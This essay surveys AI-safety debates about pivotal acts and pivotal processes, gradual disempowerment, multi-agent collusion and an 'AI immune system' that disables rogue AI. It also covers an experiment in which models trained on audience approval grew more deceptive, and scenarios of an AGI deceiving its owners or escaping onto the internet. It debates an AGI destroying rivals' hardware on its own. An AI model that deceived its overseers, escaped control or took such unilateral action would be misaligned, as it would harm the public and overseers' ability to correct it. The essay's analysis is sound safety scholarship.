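In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, published *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a single group, and whether they intend the harm. The first of its six types is harm from many creators, none of them clearly accountable. In October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch described a danger he called "industrial dehumanization", in which industries gradually stop depending on people and stop serving them. He chose to work in healthcare because that industry has to attend to human needs.

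*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including Critch's earlier co-author David Krueger, supplied a mechanism that the 2021 thread had lacked, and it doesn't require rival widget makers to cooperate. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that can tax automated companies and defend itself with machines has less reason to listen to voters. Losing influence in one area makes the losses in others worse, since wealth buys political influence and both shape culture.

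One commenter on the paper repeated the objection from 2021, citing Kosoy and Christiano. The commenter doubted that humanity as a whole would lose control if developers could align each system with its user's intentions at little extra cost, and worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. Another critic of arguments like the paper's pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a third AI to enforce a treaty. But a faithful AI adviser protects only people who still have some power to act on its advice. That would include Shulman's heads of government, but not a worker with no job, no shares and a vote that no longer counts for much.

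Lewis Hammond and many colleagues addressed the technical side in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguished three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict between systems with different goals; and collusion against the interests of others. The Flash War is a case of conflict. The Production Web needs something closer to collusion, which is what Christiano had asked Critch to demonstrate.

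In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tested whether competition can make AI systems behave badly despite instructions to behave well. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on what the audiences preferred. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. Deception increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

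Critch could argue that a contest for customers and votes caused the problem by rewarding dishonesty. Christiano could point out that the resulting models were individually misaligned, so a developer could examine and retrain them one at a time. El and Zou used small models and artificial audiences, and they trained directly on approval, with no penalty for lying. A company could add such a penalty, but if honesty reduced its sales, it would face the same choice as the board that dropped its check-ins.

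## Should one actor or many institutions end the danger?

Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act, and in September 2021 he explained why to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. According to the transcript, he expected that at best a few actors would have AGI to themselves for between three months and two years, and could choose not to make it powerful enough to kill everyone. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would make it too intelligent. Somebody therefore had to stop the others during that initial period. Yudkowsky thought stopping them would require AGI, because if people could do it without AGI they could do it already, and he knew of nothing that would work.

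In June 2022, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, that there was no gentler version, or "pivotal weak act". Such an act would use an AGI too weak to be dangerous to do something people can't do today, and it would prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He thought a chatbot that made good scientific arguments on Twitter might be safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, would stop Facebook, but a machine that could do that could also kill everyone if its makers had aligned it badly.

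Yudkowsky used burning the GPUs as a stand-in for the act he really had in mind, which he did not name. He chose it because it was about as powerful and about as far outside acceptable politics, though he thought the real act would be easier to align. Ngo suggested a milder use of AGI, having it make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this was more dangerous than having it design tiny machines to melt chips, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo said this was a crux for him. He thought an AI might become much better than people at understanding the world without becoming much better at pursuing goals in it.

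Yudkowsky's argument has a gap even if he was right about AI. People had not yet found a way to stop AGI by themselves, and he inferred that they could not. But some things are impossible only while governments see no danger, and AI itself may lead them to see it.

### The step that Critch rejected

Critch's reply in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* makes use of this gap. He set out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

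1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

He accepted the first two claims, although he wanted the second to refer to what the world allows, not what one group allows. He denied that the third follows. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders with no stake in the company. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force and at the last minute.

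He also argued that intending to carry out such an act does harm long before anyone does it. A laboratory that planned to hack its competitors, wreck their chips or threaten them would have to hire people who could tolerate that plan. Other institutions would distrust it and stop cooperating. As the laboratory grew, its staff would come to distrust one another, since a recruit with ordinary opinions might look like a potential traitor. If it obtained a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a rival could stop them.

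Critch also predicted that other companies would learn of the plan as people changed jobs, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get there first. He gave no cases or data for any of these predictions. The one about rivals is the most plausible, because it only requires them to believe that the plan exists, which they could do even if the laboratory would never carry it out.

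Critch did want someone to be able to shut down a runaway AI. He agreed with what he called Idea A, that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. The emergency might be an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, or a country that is building one recklessly. He thought disabling chips was much better than bombing buildings. He rejected Idea B, that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these tools, because an AGI that carried out or even recommended an attack on other people's property might be deceiving its owners, and they might not be able to tell.

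A commenter objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Telling a worried laboratory that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can make the United Nations care. The commenter added that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about convincing global institutions, rather than guilty of the fallacy he attributed to them. This is a good objection to Critch's presentation. The third step follows much more easily if we add a premise about how institutions will behave, and the dispute is then about whether that premise is true.

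Another commenter suggested that a plan would take both technical and political skill, and that people with less of one would need more of the other. The only exceptions would be someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement, who would need no political skill, and someone who ruled the world, who would need no technical skill. The commenter also argued that shocks change priorities, even though they don't make politicians wiser, so the useful work is to prepare before they come. For example, a vaccine maker who already knew the regulators and had factories and trial designs ready would have won approval much faster when COVID-19 arrived.

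Some commenters doubted that the first safe AGI would need to stop anyone. It might protect people directly, for instance with vaccines against engineered viruses, or help rivals reach compromises. It might also threaten to shut down any AI that attacked, which would break fewer norms than shutting them all down in advance. If such measures worked, Critch's second step would be false as well as his third. The person who proposed this later noticed a major limitation: a cautious project may grow more slowly than reckless ones and lose the lead its protection depends on.

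A truly aligned AGI might see that its owners had a bad strategy and correct it, but this would not resolve Critch's worry about intentions, because the distrust and racing would already have happened. The kind of system Yudkowsky hoped for also would not be suited to making this correction. He told Ngo that the first workable alignment method would consist almost entirely of getting the AI not to think about dangerous topics. A system that avoids thinking about human psychology would make a poor adviser on how rival laboratories will react.

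### The AI immune system

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described what he wanted instead. In his example, an "AI immune system", the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters physically disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Achieving this result would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and various states each installed them in their own territory.

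Critch quoted Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts and agreed with it. He concluded that no single actor should attempt the whole change, because an act strong enough to work would be too dangerous for one actor to perform. He claimed that a process would be safer because it could change the world piece by piece. He also claimed it would be more practical because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else or require a laboratory full of people willing to break into other companies. He said that a process would involve very difficult coordination problems, and he did not claim that humanity would succeed. He asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe.

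Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether they would send drones to kill political leaders who resisted. He said that he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

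The best reply is that Critch was comparing two ways of reaching the same outcome, so the coercion it involves counts against both. Consent also makes a difference. International inspectors already visit nuclear sites in countries that have signed treaties allowing it, whereas a company whose chips melt overnight has not agreed to that. But a rogue AI needs only one place to run, so the immune system would also have to reach countries that refuse to sign, and Critch did not say how it would do this without force.

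A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems also discussed whether such a system could work, and argued that people overrate hacking. Engineers can make some machines very hard to attack by storing the code where nothing can rewrite it, accepting only encrypted messages from known senders, and having several computers check one another. But a detector of rogue AI can't ignore unknown traffic, because that is what it has to inspect. The commenter sketched a design in which many machines read the traffic and can send only simple, fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor. Humans would review each alert before the system acts.

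Another participant answered that the designers would face four bad options. A crude detector that fires readily would shut down everyone's computers, while a crude one that fires reluctantly would miss the rogue AI. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to be right from the start, and one that gets updates could be attacked through them. The engineer had already pointed out that the system could fail without any hacking, simply by not recognising a rogue AI, and doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. The engineer also worried about false alarms, because a pulse weapon would probably arrive on something like a missile, and the suspect computer might be in Russia or China. In that case the immune system would carry the same risk as the automated deterrence in Critch's own story, the Flash War.

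### What counts as safer?

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to stop considering pivotal acts. In the act he preferred, which resembles one on Arbital's list, AGI would create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could then watch AI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. He suspected that something like this would be necessary. He also feared that flaws would go unnoticed in a plan with many actors and stages, and that committees would slow projects that might otherwise have succeeded.

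Bensinger distinguished two senses of "safer". An action can be less likely to cause harm, or less likely to be followed by harm, whatever the cause. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests for the virus. That reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing led to much more harm.

Waiting can be safer in one sense but not the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world if it acts alone now, and a 2 per cent chance if it first spends a year finding partners. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world during that year, waiting lowers the risk from the laboratory but raises the total risk to about 12 per cent. If the rival's risk is below about 3 per cent, waiting lowers the total risk too.

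Critch's argument about fear also affects this calculation. If a plan to act alone makes rivals hurry for years beforehand, it adds to their risk, and the 5 per cent understates the plan's harm. Bensinger mostly considered a project that already has AGI and little time, while Critch mostly considered the years before that, when laboratories are hiring and watching one another. Both could be right about their own period, though a laboratory can't easily hide its plans in the earlier years and reveal them once it has AGI.

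Bensinger objected most to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Even someone who thinks humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of needing one should want people to have thought about it carefully, because otherwise a frightened team may improvise one at the last minute. Critch wanted fewer ambiguous jokes about melting chip factories, which could alarm people who took them seriously. That goal doesn't require silence about serious proposals. But he had also suggested that plans for pivotal acts attract people who think like villains, and Bensinger reasonably expected that label to discourage honest discussion.

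### Sharp turns and small shifts

Jan Kulveit thought the idea of a pivotal act had already narrowed the discussion by leading people to look for sudden, dramatic interventions. The idea leaves out a programme with an 80 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If the programme worked and persuaded a fifth of the remaining developers each year, it would reach about two-thirds of them all in five years, though no single year would look pivotal.

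In an earlier thread under Raymond Arnold's post on the definition, a commenter compared AI safety to that of a nuclear power station. Armed men could in principle have stopped the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers make reactors safe mainly through many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. The commenter also expected ordinary incentives to help, since companies may find that aligned systems perform better, but did not expect this to be enough. Someone replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of heroic rescues in the past is little evidence about whether this one will need a rescue.

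Kulveit noticed that people who expect AI abilities to jump also tend to expect a sudden rescue, and suspected that one intuition produced both beliefs. Bensinger answered that the second belief follows from the first, because if AGI is an invention that suddenly works in many fields at once, people will have to respond quickly. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the speed of take-off. If take-off is slow, small shifts have time to add up, and the few months of advantage that Yudkowsky described may never occur.

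Kulveit and Bensinger gave each other's option similarly low odds. Kulveit estimated a 2 to 5 per cent chance that the solution would be a pivotal act planned as such. Bensinger estimated that, if the future is saved, there is about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process saves it. Both figures were guesses, and they don't measure quite the same thing because Bensinger's assumes that humanity survives. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously while stating how unlikely they thought it was.

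Paul Christiano also criticised pivotal acts in a June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways at once, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively, so no single step would have to be pivotal. He thought looking for a pivotal act led people to tell unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI laboratories should do.

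One commenter questioned the part about opportunities. An aligned AI can take the profitable and legal ones, but others may involve attacks that are easier to carry out than to defend against. If its owners refuse to use such attacks, an unscrupulous AI still could. Removing these opportunities might take something very like a pivotal act. This seems to be the hardest problem for the gradual approach, and it depends on facts about attack and defence in computing and biology that none of the participants claimed to know.

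They also disagreed about how well governments would cope. Kulveit pointed out that initial responses to COVID-19 ranged from very poor, as in the United States, to quite good, as in Taiwan. Someone asked whether Taiwan had done well because of its experience with the earlier SARS epidemic. If so, the example is less encouraging, because no country has similar experience with AGI.

### What laboratories and governments have done since

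MIRI itself has since called on governments to act. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. That November, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training and monitor the chips used for it.

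In Critch's terms, this agreement is closer to a pivotal process than to a pivotal act, because many states would each enforce part of it and no laboratory would use an AGI on the others. MIRI adopted it for different reasons than Critch's. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, which also rules out a pivotal act that relies on an aligned AGI. The agreement is an attempt to end the danger through human action alone, although Yudkowsky had told Ngo in 2021 that he knew of nothing humans could do by themselves. The air strikes also make the coercion explicit, which answers the questions Yudkowsky had put to Critch.

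By 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported a slowdown, which led to a legal challenge under antitrust law, an obstacle Critch had named in 2021. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

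An allegation doesn't show that the law forbids such talks, but the risk of a lawsuit could discourage them. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The legal risk mainly affects deals between companies. Governments can impose the same limits by law, and American companies are generally free to ask for such laws together. A pivotal process that included governments from the start would therefore face less antitrust risk than one that began with a pact between laboratories.

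Governments have begun to make their own proposals. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026).

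Burnham's warning somewhat supports Critch's expectation that outsiders would respond to AI's growing abilities before anyone had to act alone. The G20 is a sensible place to start, because its members include both the United States and China. But Britain has so far only proposed the compact, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (*Business Quarter*, December 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. The compact's four subjects don't include how to stop a country or company that builds a dangerous system anyway, which is the job that Critch gave to his pulse emitters and Yudkowsky to his AGI.
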